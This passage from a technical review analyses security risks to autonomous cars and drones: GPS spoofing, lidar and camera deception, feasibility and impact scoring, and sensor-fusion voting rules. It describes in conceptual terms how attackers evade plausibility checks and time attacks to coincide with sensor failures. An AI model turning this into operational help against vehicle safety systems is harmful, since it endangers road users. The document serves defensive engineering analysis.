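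Comparing GPS with an independent measurement of velocity works better here. A downward-facing camera that tracks the ground would show the drone moving west at 1 m/s, while GPS shows it as stationary. This disagreement stays at 1 m/s while the drift continues. If an alarm requires a disagreement above 0.5 m/s for ten seconds, to allow for noise, it sounds after the drone has drifted about 10 metres. A drift of 0.4 m/s would not trigger the alarm and would move the drone 24 metres in a minute.

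The second measurement has to be independent of GPS. With the acceleration error used above, an uncorrected inertial unit's velocity estimate would be wrong by 1 m/s after 20 seconds, as large as the disagreement it is supposed to reveal. Autopilots can prevent this by continually correcting the inertial estimate with GPS, but the false signal then affects both measurements.

The operator might also detect the spoofing, because the map shows the drone in place while the building slides out of the video. An operator watching closely would probably notice this, unless the camera automatically tracks the building. The spoofing would be harder to notice with a drone that loiters over an area, like the one Carter and colleagues studied, because the ground is always moving in its video.

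### Demonstrations on consumer drones

Experiments on real drones show that false positions can control where they fly. Noh and colleagues wanted a way to lead a drone carrying explosives out of an airport or military base, since jamming can leave it hovering where it is. With government approval, they tested four consumer models in field experiments and software simulations. All four moved in the directions the researchers chose, with the following errors:

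| Drone | Response when GPS fails | Response when a signal returns | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS | Under 20° |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS | Under 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its route | Under 10° |
| 3DR Solo | Hovers without GPS | Keeps hovering without GPS | Under 9° |

The middle columns show what drones do after losing GPS, which is relevant to the War Room's conclusion. Drones often lose the signal between tall buildings, so manufacturers gave them ways to wait and recover. Noh and colleagues point out that the designers of these procedures did not consider spoofing. The two DJI models return to GPS as soon as they receive a usable signal, even a false one. Signal loss and a false signal can therefore be two stages of the same attack, and a drone that handles the loss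 correctly may still accept the false signal.

The 3DR Solo has a check similar to the one in the drifting example. Every 100 milliseconds, it compares the GPS velocity with a velocity predicted from its inertial sensors, and it stops using GPS after counting more than ten errors. Noh and colleagues still steered the drone by keeping the false signal within the check's tolerance. A designer therefore cannot assume that such a check is enough, and has to work out how far the drone could move before the check reacts.

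In 2014, Kerns and colleagues showed in simulation that false GPS signals could push a drone roughly in an intended direction, although its course kept changing. Their simulated drone had no GPS fail-safe, so the simulation could not show how a consumer drone would react. In 2015, Huang and Yang made a DJI drone land by giving it a false position inside a no-fly zone.

A safety feature produced that unsafe landing command. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) reports that manufacturers typically load restricted areas onto their drones in advance. The drone then has to compare these areas with its estimate of its own position, so a false estimate could also let it enter a restricted area.

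All four tested models date from before 2019, so the measured errors may not apply to current drones. The experiments also covered only movement, and Noh and colleagues did not test whether an operator would notice the deception or whether a reconnaissance mission would fail.

### Interference in everyday airspace

Recent data suggest that a drone may encounter false signals even when nobody is targeting it. *GPS Attacks* (Shostack + Associates, 2026), a security advisory, compiles several sources, mostly from crewed aviation. OPSGROUP reported in 2024 that spoofing affected an average of 1,500 flights a day, up from 300 in the first half of that year. It called this a 500% increase, but the figures show a 400% increase. The affected flights were concentrated in the Middle East, including around Cyprus and Lebanon.

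In December 2025, the *New York Times* used data from Stanford's GPS Lab to report that at least one in five flights in the Caribbean had experienced GPS trouble since early September. Shostack + Associates searched NASA's database of voluntary safety reports, which come mainly from flights in the United States and American operators, and found a sustained increase in matching reports from late 2023. The search terms included "test" and "received" as well as "jam" and "spoof", so the count is not limited to deliberate attacks.

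Jamming remains the most common form of interference. In Ukraine, both sides disrupt satellite signals to defend themselves against drones and missiles, and according to the advisory, attacks there and in the Middle East have persisted for more than a year. This weakens the argument, made by stakeholders in Bakirtzis and colleagues' analysis, that an enemy would have too little time to prepare, because a reconnaissance drone is likely to fly in such places, where the transmitters may already be running.

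The figures are less useful for analysing the drifting drone. They count affected flights but do not record how fast the false positions moved, so they cannot show how often a check for sudden jumps would have worked. Airliners also differ from small drones in their equipment and altitude, and they have crews who can navigate by other means.

For analysts, the most useful part of the advisory may be a simple grid. It lists position and time separately as unaffected, jammed or spoofed, which gives nine combinations. The user writes down the worst outcome for each combination and leaves likelihood until later. In the War Room, such a grid would have prompted the analyst to consider a false position as well as a missing one. It would also have prompted the analyst to consider false time, which could put the wrong date or hour on a genuine picture of the right place.

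## Ranking the scenarios

The grid in the GPS advisory leaves likelihood until later, and STPA-Sec omits it. An STPA-Sec analysis produces an unranked list of scenarios, which can be long. Shimizu and colleagues had 102 attack scenarios for a single emergency brake. A team that can test only ten of them has to choose by the severity of the outcome alone, or by both severity and how hard the attack is to carry out.

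### The case for severity alone

Engineers can estimate how often a wheel-speed sensor fails by running a thousand of them, but the frequency of attacks is harder to estimate because attackers adapt to defenses. If a carmaker shields the lidar, someone who wants to stop the car can target the camera instead, so the record of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. GPS spoofing is one of the few attacks of this kind whose frequency has been measured. The number of flights it affected each day grew fivefold within 2024, so an estimate from the start of that year would have been far too low by the end.

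Analysts also know the severity earlier. STPA is most useful before anyone has chosen the camera or trained the recogniser, when nobody can tell how long an attacker would need to defeat them. But analysts have already listed the losses, and stakeholders can rank them, as the commanders and designers did for Carter and colleagues' drone.

Ranking by severity worked for the drone because its losses differed in kind. It is less useful for an emergency braking system, where nearly all scenarios end in a collision, either with a pedestrian the car failed to detect or with the vehicle behind. Both can kill, so most of the scenarios tie for the highest severity.

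Severity ratings also involve more judgement than they seem to. In the TARA of a camera classifier, Ghosh classes errors at stop signs and pedestrian crossings as traffic violations, which he rates as moderate financial damage. He rates congestion as severe operational damage, the same severity as death. Congestion therefore ranks above a misread stop sign, an odd result that arises because each kind of damage may have only one category of impact, even when several could apply. *A Quantitative Methodology for Systemic Impact Assessment of Cyber Threats* (2025) proposes measuring impact by simulation, which would make the result depend less on the assessor.

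### The case for adding feasibility

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of California report, argues that an attack that works well in an experiment may be too expensive, conspicuous or awkward to set up for anyone to try. It scores attacks by how likely somebody is to use them in daily life, and printed images ranked among the three riskiest of its eight categories. A companion brief, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, likewise describes physical attacks that need no access to the car's internal systems as the most practical.

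Feasibility, as ISO/SAE 21434 defines it, avoids part of the objection to frequencies because it measures what an attack requires of the attacker. An engineer can estimate the price of a laser without knowing anyone's intentions. But the estimate goes out of date, because the first team to build an attack may need months and the second can follow the published paper.

Carmakers have to rate feasibility anyway, as part of a TARA. United Nations vehicle regulations and ISO/SAE 21434 require a TARA, as Benyahya, Collen and colleagues explain in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They also argue that existing TARA frameworks suit conventional vehicles but fall short for connected and automated ones.

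A team can reconcile the two positions by using feasibility to decide which scenario to work on first while keeping the difficult attacks on the list. This respects STPA's worst-case rule, which covers what belongs in the analysis, not the order in which engineers handle the scenarios.

### Ghosh's feasibility scores

Ghosh's combined method assigns each cause found with STPA-Sec, such as tape on a sign or light on a lens, to a STRIDE class and then scores it as in a TARA. Ghosh and three co-authors had already described an integrated approach in an *IEEE Access* article, which the survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites. The scores below come from the 2024 dissertation.

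The analyst scores each attack on five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment. A higher score means a harder attack. Taping over a traffic sign scores zero on all five, because a layman can do it within a day using public knowledge and no special tools. Ghosh gives malware in the classification code a total of 18: 4 for about a month's work, 6 for requiring an expert, 3 for restricted knowledge, 1 for an easy opportunity and 4 for equipment.

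The sum then falls into a band, and each band has a feasibility value F:

| Sum | Feasibility | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | High | 2 |
| 14–19 | Medium | 1.5 |
| 20–24 | Low | 1 |
| 25 or more | Very low | 0 |

If several attack paths lead to the same threat, the easiest one decides. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* follows the same rule, but scores each attack method in the tree before adding up the paths. The impact I is 0 for negligible damage, 1 for moderate, 1.5 for major and 2 for severe. The risk is

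R = 1 + I × F,

which runs from 1 to 5. Because F is 0 for a very low feasibility, every such threat has a risk of 1, whether it would scratch a bumper or kill someone. For a severe impact, one extra point on the sum costs at most one unit of risk at the first two boundaries. Between 24 and 25 it costs two, taking the risk from 3 to 1.

### Checking the published table

The dissertation scores five attack paths. The table compares the dissertation's ratings with those its own bands would give. It also gives the risk for a severe impact as if each path were the only one.

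| Attack path | Sum | Published rating | Rating by the bands | Published risk | Risk by the bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the lens | 4 | High | High | 5 | 5 |
| Remote attack on the camera's automatic controls | 15 | High | Medium | 5 | 4 |
| Remote light that causes lens flare | 34 | Medium | Very low | 4 | 1 |
| Physical access to the car's network or a control unit | 27 | Very low | Very low | 1 | 1 |
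| Malware in the classification code | 18 | Medium | Medium | 4 | 4 |

Two of the five ratings do not match the bands. The error in the second row is harmless because the sticker leads to the same threat and is easier. The error for lens flare changes the result because lens flare is the only published path to its threat. Ghosh lists this threat among three that need treatment because most of their risk values are 3 or more. By the bands, its risk would be 1 in every damage category, and it would not be on the list.

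The label or one of the scores may be wrong. Lens flare scores 17 for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 4 for opportunity and 7 for equipment. The other remote attack on the camera scores only 1 for time. If lens flare also scored 1 for time, its total would be 18 and the published rating of Medium would be correct. A time score of 4, which stands for about a month, would bring the total to 21, which counts as Low.

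| Score for time | Sum | Feasibility | Risk for a severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 34 | Very low | 1 |
| 4 | 21 | Low | 3 |
| 1 | 18 | Medium | 4 |

One person's estimate of preparation time therefore moves the same attack from the bottom of the scale almost to the top. The sticker's rating is more stable, because its sum could rise by nine points before the rating changed. An analyst can identify fragile ratings by moving each factor one level up and down, and can report the range of results along with the score.

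### A factor for the recogniser's robustness

Ghosh's combined method adds a sixth factor, the robustness of the recognition model, to the standard's five. Ghosh reasons that a more robust model is harder to attack through the camera. No standard measure of robustness exists, so Ghosh converts other researchers' test results into points and scores three cases.

The first scenario is a set of attacks that use printed speed limit signs against a recogniser whose defence keeps its accuracy at 80–90%. The second is a patch on the back of a truck, and the defences against it score 0.5 to 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third concerns traffic cones, which the model recognises in 65.8% of abnormal scenes. Ghosh assumes that this model has no defence against attacks.

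| Case | Five original factors | Robustness | Total | Published rating | Rating by the original bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed speed limit signs | 14 | 3 | 17 | Low | Medium |
| Patch on a truck | 7 | 2 | 9 | Moderate | High |
| Traffic cones | 7 | 1 | 8 | High | High |

The new ratings use a new scale from 0 to 18, divided into three groups (0–6, 7–12 and 13–18). The lens-flare attack's score of 34 would not fit on it. The scale also doesn't explain all the ratings, because the cases that scored 8 and 9 are both in the middle group, but one is rated High and the other Moderate.

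Robustness contributes little to the scores directly. The first two cases are eight points apart, and seven of those points come from the attacker's time and equipment. Ghosh argues that a weaker model lets an attacker succeed with less of both, so robustness also affects the scores indirectly through those factors.

The second and third cases differ only by one point of robustness. That point does not seem to reflect resistance to attack, which is poor in both. The robustness values of 3, 2 and 1 match the number of conditions (normal, abnormal and adversarial) in which each model does well, and Ghosh assumes that the truck detector copes with abnormal scenes. This assumption makes an attack look harder, even though it concerns scenes with no attacker. The robustness factor also describes only the recogniser, and Wang and colleagues' stop-sign tests showed that an attack can defeat a recogniser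 in most frames without changing what the car does.

### Crash statistics as a measure of impact

The combined method also replaces the four impact levels with a formula based on the type of object that the classifier gets wrong:

I = severity × occurrence + recovery time + financial loss.

Ghosh fills it in with data on crashes in Michigan in December 2022. Severity is an average on a scale from 0 to 3, and occurrence is the share of all crashes that involved that object. The last two columns are calculated from the dissertation's figures.

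| Object | Severity | Occurrence | Recovery (months) | Loss ($ million) | Impact I | Loss per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.298 | 0.0253 | 4.65 | 259.9 | 264.6 | $1.3 million |
| Vehicle | 0.191 | 0.2147 | 0.48 | 204.8 | 205.3 | $120,000 |
| Cyclist or motorcyclist | 0.788 | 0.0066 | 2.15 | 25.3 | 27.5 | $490,000 |
| Animal | 0.0208 | 0.753 | 0.044 | 22.9 | 23.0 | $3,900 |

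The impact is supposed to lie between 0 and 3. Adding months to millions of dollars puts it far outside that range, and the dollars make up almost all of the score. (By Ghosh's inputs, the pedestrians' recovery time should be 3.8 months, but the correction hardly affects the total.) Vehicles score over seven times as high as cyclists and motorcyclists, although a crash with a cyclist or motorcyclist is on average about four times as severe. This is because the financial loss is summed over all crashes in a category, and the data contain 1,683 vehicle crashes and only 52 with cyclists or motorcyclists.

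These counts reintroduce the frequencies that critics of likelihood wanted to exclude, because they measure how often accidental crashes happen. An attacker who wants a car to fail to detect a cyclist needs only one cyclist in the right place, even if cyclists are rare. Loss per crash is a better guide to impact, and it ranks cyclists and motorcyclists well above vehicles.

The last change divides the risk by a mitigation factor:

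R = (1 + I × F) / (1 + M).

M is the sum of two ratings, each from 0 to 2, for how well the system can control the attack and how well it can detect it. M's maximum of 4 reduces the risk to a fifth. M is useful for comparing a design before and after a safeguard is added. But in a first ranking, M should be 0 unless the safeguard already exists. Otherwise, the analyst will rank a scenario too low because of a detector that hasn't been built.

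### Bayesian networks

*Quantitative risk assessment for connected automated vehicles* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities instead of bands. According to *UniSTPA*, the method extends STPA-SafeSec with the STRIDE threat classes and combines the result with a Bayesian network. STPA-SafeSec maps functions to physical components, and STRIDE categorizes the attacks on those components.

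A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box is an event and each arrow means that one event affects the probability of another. Each box has a table that gives the probability of its event for every combination of inputs. Software uses these tables to calculate the probability of the final outcome and can update it when new evidence arrives. The quality of the result depends on where the probabilities in the tables come from.

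A smaller study of GPS spoofing sets out its sources in full, though it does not use STPA. Behfarnia and Eslami (2019), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Bayesian Defense Graphs*, modelled six techniques that a car could use to detect a false signal. One of them, a timing check, combines a test of the signal's arrival time with a test of clock consistency. In one version of the model, the first test detects a false signal with a probability of 0.57 and the second with 0.34. The chance that the signal gets through the check is 0.005 if both tests detect it, 0.05 if only the first does, 0.10 if only the second does, and 0.995 if neither does. Altogether,

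P = 0.57 × 0.34 × 0.005 + 0.57 × 0.66 × 0.05 + 0.43 × 0.34 × 0.10 + 0.43 × 0.66 × 0.995 ≈ 0.32.

A false signal would therefore pass the timing check about a third of the time, usually because both tests missed it. This is the chance that an attempt succeeds if someone makes one, so the network does not have to include predictions of attackers' choices.

Behfarnia and Eslami put the chance of a successful attack at 5.3% with authentication alone and 0.0078% with all six techniques together. These figures are less precise than they look because the inputs are the same kind of scores that Ghosh adds up. To get the detection probability for the arrival-time test, they rated expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment as 2, 1, 3 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, then divided the total of 7 by the maximum of 12. The 0.57 above is a score from a ten-point scale for software vulnerabilities, divided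 by ten. Neither figure measures how often the test detects a false signal. The two sets of inputs give similar results, which Behfarnia and Eslami note is unsurprising because the inputs are so close.

When the model includes a 10% error level for the countermeasures, the chance of defeating all six techniques rises to 0.13%, about 17 times the original figure. Authentication alone then lets through 5.8% of attacks, but adding the timing check raises this to 8.2%. An extra defence should not make spoofing easier, so the model's figures are a weak basis for choosing between defences.

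Liu has since co-written a criticism of the method that joins STPA-SafeSec to a Bayesian network. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) counts it among methods that analyse safety and security side by side without modelling how a fault and an attack influence each other. If a hardware fault and a successful attack each have a 1% chance, the chance of both is 0.01% when they are independent, but 1% when one always accompanies the other. Li, Liu and Li model this dependence with a copula, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one according to how strongly the events depend on each other. They prove that the joint risk rises with this dependence, and find that prompt security patches reduce it.

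In their model, attacks arrive at an assumed rate that grows over time, λ(t) = αt^β, where α and β set its size and acceleration. Fitting such a curve to sensor deception would require data on attackers that hardly anyone has. The benefit of patching also applies only partly to these attacks, because an update can improve a recogniser or a consistency check but cannot keep a laser from reaching the lidar.

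## Turning loss scenarios into security constraints

Once a team has decided which scenarios to handle first, it has to turn each one into a condition that engineers can implement and test. Omitola and colleagues' constraint for the uncrewed boat, that its navigation module must assure the integrity of satellite signals, is not yet such a condition because it does not define what a loss of integrity would look like on board or what the boat should do about it.

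### What makes a constraint testable

A usable constraint specifies the sensor disagreement to detect, the safe response and the time allowed. For an attack that hides a pedestrian from a car's lidar, the constraint might read: "If the radar and the camera report an obstacle ahead and the lidar reports a clear lane, the car must start braking within 0.4 seconds." A tester can create this disagreement in a simulator or on a track and measure whether the car starts braking in time.

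The time allowed depends on speed. If the sensors can detect a pedestrian at distance d, and the car travels at speed v and brakes with a constant deceleration a, it has

t = (d − v²/2a) / v

to notice the disagreement and start braking. With an illustrative detection distance of 60 metres and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the results are:

| Speed | Braking distance | Time left before braking must start |
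|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 3.5 s |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 1.3 s |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 0.4 s |
| 120 km/h | 69 m | None |

The 0.4-second limit therefore works for a car at 100 km/h. At 120 km/h no cross-check is fast enough, so the constraint has to limit the speed instead.

Sensors can also disagree without an attack, because they differ in range and noise. The constraint therefore also needs a threshold, like the one for the drifting drone, whose alarm ignored small velocity differences and waited ten seconds before triggering.

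Formal notation makes missing parts easier to notice. In a dissertation on STPA for software, Abdulkhaleq translates unsafe scenarios into linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, and generates test cases from the STPA results. A first attempt at the lidar constraint in this notation would be

G (disagreement → F braking),

which means that whenever the sensors disagree, the car brakes at some later point. A car that brakes after hitting the pedestrian satisfies this formula, so the analyst has to add a deadline, for example as a number of processing cycles. "Assure the integrity of the signal" cannot become a formula at all until somebody defines the event that breaks it.

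### From causes to requirements at Waterloo

Two publications from the University of Waterloo in Canada apply this approach to an emergency braking system: a master's thesis by Sharma (2019), *Considering Safety and Security in AV Functions*, and a workshop paper by Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*. The system is for a level 4 automated car, which has no human driver to fall back on. The team had an existing vehicle that needed a formal safety analysis, but they did the analysis without reference to its design to avoid bias.

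The brake has to act at what the team calls the collision imminent braking distance, which varies with the car's speed and the road. Constraint SC 1 requires a braking command whenever the car is closer to an object than this distance, and SC 3 requires enough braking force. A tester can check both against the true distance. But the brake's computer has only measured distances and speeds, so the analysis must also cover why these measurements might be wrong.

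Sharma and colleagues built a grid to find those reasons. For the sensors, the controller, the actuator and the controlled process, the analyst considers whether information could be missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed. Each problem can result from spoofing, component failure, an unmet electrical requirement or a communication failure, which gives 64 combinations. The grid replaced a longer procedure. The team had drafted twelve detailed scenarios, but the causes began to repeat after three, so they kept only the basic scenarios.

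In Sharma's printed example, the computer cannot predict another object's path because the car's speed reading is missing, and spoofing is one of the four reasons given. Spoofing normally produces a false reading, not a missing one, so this entry fits jamming better. The grid also contains the more dangerous combination, an incorrect speed caused by spoofing, but neither publication works through it.

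A second table records the reasoning behind each cause. For example, if the computer predicts an object's path wrongly, it may place the object farther from the car's path than it is and send no brake command. The team then rewrote the safety constraints to exclude the causes and derived technical requirements from them. The two requirements in the thesis concern the sensor interface. It must be fail-operational (able to keep working after a fault) and meet ASIL D, the strictest safety level in ISO 26262. It must also be secure according to SAE J3061, a guidebook for vehicle cybersecurity.

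Neither requirement says what to do about a false reading. A spoofed interface has not failed, and J3061 mainly describes a process for engineers to follow. The speed reading shows what is missing. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If an attacker makes the computer register only 10 m/s, it will calculate a braking distance of 6.25 metres and brake far too late. The car will hit the obstacle at

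√(20² − 2 × 8 × 6.25) ≈ 17 m/s.

The right-hand column of the next table is this reference's own version of the chain.

| Stage | Waterloo example | Version for a false speed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | No braking command within the imminent-collision distance | The same |
| Cause | The speed reading is missing because of spoofing | An attacker makes the speed reading too low |
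| Constraint on the vehicle | The brake must issue a command within that distance | The same |
| Technical requirement | The sensor interface is fail-operational, meets ASIL D and follows SAE J3061 | If two independent speed measurements differ by more than 1 m/s for 0.2 seconds, the brake must use the higher one |

When the car uses the higher speed, an attacker who raises one measurement to 30 m/s can make it brake 56 metres from an obstacle instead of 25. Braking early is the lesser danger here, but a driver behind may not expect it.

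The team finally compared its requirements with the existing vehicle, which was designed to be fail-operational and to meet ASIL D. Sharma and colleagues report that the comparison produced a list of changes to make the architecture safer and more secure, and that they modified the design. Neither publication lists the gaps or the changes, so readers cannot tell whether any gap involved a spoofed sensor, or whether including spoofing revealed a weakness that an ordinary safety analysis would have missed.

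Sharma also proposes checking the requirement for a secure interface by calculating how well different attack detectors work together. The test system is a vehicle on a treadmill, with detectors that monitor its movement, computers and network. With a good movement monitor and a medium-quality detector on the computers, the calculated detection rate is 87.7% and the false-alarm rate is 10.5%. Replacing the movement monitor with a poor one raises the false-alarm rate to 52.9%, which contradicts Sharma's conclusion that one poor detector makes little difference. Even a 10.5% rate would mean about six false alarms a minute if the system decided once a second, far too many for alarms to trigger the brakes. The scenario called GPS spoofing alters location messages inside the system and does not involve a receiver accepting a false satellite signal.

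### Loss scenario trees

The Waterloo grid lists causes without showing how each one develops. Li and colleagues show this with loss scenario trees, which have four layers. The root is an unsafe control action. The second layer lists the components that could cause it, and the third gives the type of threat or failure, using the six STRIDE classes plus accidental failure. The fourth traces the path of the attack or fault, with AND gates for events that must occur together and OR gates for alternatives.

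The root of the published tree is needless braking, in which the car brakes although the obstacle is farther away than the safe distance. Its branches include false lidar points, a lidar saturated by strong light, and forged commands to the brake module. False points lead to needless braking because the car responds to an obstacle that is not there. A saturated lidar would do so only if the computer treats missing lidar data as a reason to stop, and Li and colleagues do not say whether it does. A constraint on degraded operation would have to specify how the computer responds to missing lidar data.

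From the tree, Li and colleagues refine the requirement to keep a safe distance into six safety constraints and four security constraints. Four of the ten concern sensors:

- The sensors must accurately detect and measure the position and speed of surrounding vehicles and obstacles.
- The design must include redundant sensors.
- The car must use high-performance information fusion.
- The car must ensure the integrity of sensor data and prevent tampering or falsification.

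The other six cover delays, communication between vehicles, intrusion detection and authentication of control units. The integrity constraint has the same problem as the one in the boat study. Redundant sensors and fusion, which Li and colleagues class as safety constraints, would protect better against false light, but the constraints include no rule for combining the readings.

To derive that rule, the analyst needs a tree for missed braking as well as one for needless braking, because a rule that blocks phantom obstacles may make real ones easier to hide.

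Li and colleagues compare their constraints with each other and mark six conflicts between security measures and limits on delay. Encryption and authentication take computing time, which can slow the response to an emergency. Based on the earlier table of speeds, an extra delay of 50 milliseconds would use up about an eighth of the time available at 100 km/h, but less than 2% at 50 km/h.

### The level of automation and the safe response

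The safe response depends on who can take over the driving. Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui (2018), in *Integrating Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Security Analysis Using STPA Method*, argue that the choice of countermeasures should depend on the level of driving automation, which ISO 26262 does not consider. They add STPA to the safety analysis and use the Six-Step Model to keep the safety and security results consistent. Their abstract names no sensor constraints.

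A later study does apply the idea to sensors. *Collaborative Analysis Framework of Safety and Security for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cui, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2019) states that cars at higher levels of automation need more fail-operational mechanisms to keep operating safely after a failure or an attack. In the table below, the middle column follows the paper's description of the levels, and the right-hand column adds what this implies for a constraint for when sensors disagree.

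| Level | Who takes over | Response to a disagreement about an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A driver who is already responsible for watching the road | Warn the driver, and brake if time is short |
| 3 | A person who must be ready to take over | Slow down first, then ask the person to take over |
| 4 and 5 | The system itself | Slow down or stop using the remaining sensors |

Handover is too slow to be the only response at level 3. If a person needed five seconds to take control, a car at 80 km/h would travel 111 metres in that time, well past an obstacle 60 metres ahead. Handover is more useful for a disagreement that persists after the car has slowed down, such as a lidar that keeps reporting objects the other sensors do not confirm.

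The car also has to detect a problem before it can request help. Spoofing a lidar causes no component fault, so disagreement between the sensors has to trigger the request.

Cui and colleagues do not apply the principle in their example. They work out countermeasures for a lidar in detail, but give the same list for every level of automation.

### Which constraints work against false signals

The lidar list comes from a set of linked tables. The Six-Step Model, which Sabaliauskaite, Adepu and Mathur introduced in *A six-step model for safety and security analysis of cyber-physical systems*, connects a system's functions, structure, failures and attacks with its safety and security countermeasures. Cui and colleagues record some of the connections by hand and calculate the others. One table, AB, shows which attacks cause which failures. Another, XB, shows which safety countermeasures cover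 which failures, with a higher number for full coverage than for partial coverage. Multiplying them gives the coverage of attacks,

XA = XB · ABᵀ,

where ᵀ means that the rows and columns of AB change places.

Cui and colleagues count a second lidar as full coverage for a failed lidar, and a radar as partial coverage. If a spoofing attack counts as a cause of lidar failure, the formula gives the second lidar full coverage of spoofing too. Full coverage is right for a broken lidar, because the spare still works, but wrong for spoofing, because an attacker with a laser may be able to deceive both units in the same way. They suggest radar mainly because a second lidar is expensive, but a better reason to choose radar is that it works on a different physical principle.

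They also list filtering and authentication as partial protection against lidar spoofing, although authentication does not stop false light. The published constraints and countermeasures fall into five groups, which differ in how they work against a false signal:

| Group | Published examples | Effect when a sensor receives a false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check between sensors | Redundant sensors and fusion (Li and colleagues); radar in addition to lidar (Cui and colleagues) | Reveals the false reading if another sensor still measures correctly |
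| Plausibility check | Filtering of lidar data (Cui and colleagues); the 3DR Solo drone's velocity check | Rejects impossible readings, but accepts false ones that stay within the limits |
| Authentication | Authentication of every control unit (Li and colleagues); a token on each drone's location report (Howard) | None, because a genuine sensor sends the data |
| Degraded mode | A fail-operational sensor interface (Sharma); completing the route and returning home when the command link is jammed (Howard) | Limits the harm, but only after another check has detected the deception |
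| Handover | A person ready to take over at level 3 (Cui and colleagues) | Adds a view of the road that the attacker has not falsified, if there is time |

Only cross-checks and plausibility checks can detect the deception on board. A patient attacker can stay within the limits of a plausibility check, so detection depends mostly on cross-checks. These can conflict with other constraints. Cui and colleagues point out that fusion needs access to data from several sensors, which encryption may restrict. A designer who adds encryption should therefore test that the fusion software still receives every reading in time.

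### Three sensors and one attacker

Sensor-diverse fusion combines sensors that work on different physical principles, so that one spoofed sensor does not determine the result by itself. Its success depends on the rule for combining the sensors' reports. In the illustrative table below, a lidar, a radar and a camera each report either an obstacle or a clear lane. An attacker controls the lidar and always makes it report the opposite of the truth.

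| True situation | Lidar (attacked) | Radar | Camera | Brake if any sensor reports an obstacle | Brake only if all three do | Brake if at least two do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, daylight | Clear | Obstacle | Obstacle | Brakes | Fails to brake | Brakes |
| Empty lane, daylight | Obstacle | Clear | Clear | Brakes needlessly | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| Pedestrian, darkness | Clear | Obstacle | Clear | Brakes | Fails to brake | Fails to brake |

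Braking on any single report defeats an attempt to hide the pedestrian, but lets the attacker stop the car with a phantom. Requiring all three reports has the opposite effect. The majority rule handles both attacks in daylight, because the radar and the camera are both correct and outvote the lidar. In darkness, if the attacker hides the pedestrian from the lidar, the camera misses the pedestrian too. Only the radar reports the pedestrian, so the car does not brake.

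The same reasoning works for any number of sensors. Suppose a car has n sensors and brakes when at least k of them report an obstacle, and that w sensors are wrong for whatever reason. If the obstacle is real, n − w sensors report it, so the car brakes only if n − w is at least k. If the lane is empty, w sensors report a phantom, so the car ignores it only if w is less than k. Some value of k can satisfy both conditions only if

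n ≥ 2w + 1.

A system with three sensors can therefore tolerate one wrong sensor. Tolerating one attack and one failure together takes five sensors and a threshold of three. If darkness can make the camera miss objects but never invent them, four sensors with a threshold of two are enough, because two sensors would still report a real pedestrian and only the attacked sensor would report a phantom.

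These counts assume that the attacker controls one sensor. In a car with two lidars and a camera, an attacker who can deceive one lidar may be able to deceive the other and outvote the camera. An object shaped to mislead both a camera and a lidar also makes two sensors wrong. Voting also requires the sensors to measure the same thing, so it cannot confirm a stop sign.

The majority rule also assumes that an attack and a failure will not coincide, and the published methods do little to test this. The Waterloo team assumed well-maintained sensors with clean camera lenses, and its grid assigns one reason to each bad reading. Cui and colleagues' tables link individual attacks to individual failures, with no entry for an attack on the lidar while the camera is blind. Li and colleagues' trees could represent this combination with an AND gate, but each attack they describe acts alone. They also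 note that separate teams usually handle safety and security, which makes a combined case easier to miss.

Attackers can time a lidar attack to coincide with a camera failure. If the camera misses pedestrians during a tenth of all driving time, a lidar attack at a random moment would defeat the majority rule one time in ten, but an attacker who waits for the camera to fail would defeat it every time.

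Designers can reduce this risk if the car can detect that its camera is unreliable and exclude it from the vote. The lidar and the radar may then disagree with no third sensor to break the tie, so the constraint has to specify a response that is acceptable whichever one is right. It could require the car to slow to 50 km/h whenever the camera cannot confirm obstacles, and to brake if either remaining sensor reports one. At that speed, a car that detects a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and takes one second to react can stop with a deceleration of about 2.1 m/s², roughly a quarter of the emergency braking assumed above. A phantom obstacle at that distance would cause a gentle stop, with less risk of a rear-end collision, and the car would still stop for a pedestrian whom the attacker had hidden from the lidar.

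## Testing whether combining different sensors resists attack

Counting sensor votes without simulation treats each sensor as either right or wrong. In a moving car, an attack may weaken a sensor only at some distances, and the software that combines the readings needs time to decide. Shimizu and colleagues examined both effects in their emergency brake, using the simulator they had built to test their attack scenarios.

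### A jammed radar, with and without a camera

The simulator can calculate the brake command twice, once from the sensor readings and once from the true positions and speeds. Comparing the two shows whether the car has met SC1, the constraint that it must brake in time. The simulator supports 278 driving situations, which follow the Japanese and European test programmes for emergency braking.

The published experiments use one of these situations. A car travels at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who crosses from behind stationary vehicles, while a jammer ahead of the car interferes with its radar. When radar was the only sensor, the car was more likely to hit the pedestrian if the jammer was stronger or closer.

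In the next experiment, Shimizu and colleagues placed the jammer 30 metres away and gave it the same signal strength as the car's own radar. The radar detected the pedestrian only when the distance was close to zero, and the car hit her. When they added the camera, the car stopped in time.

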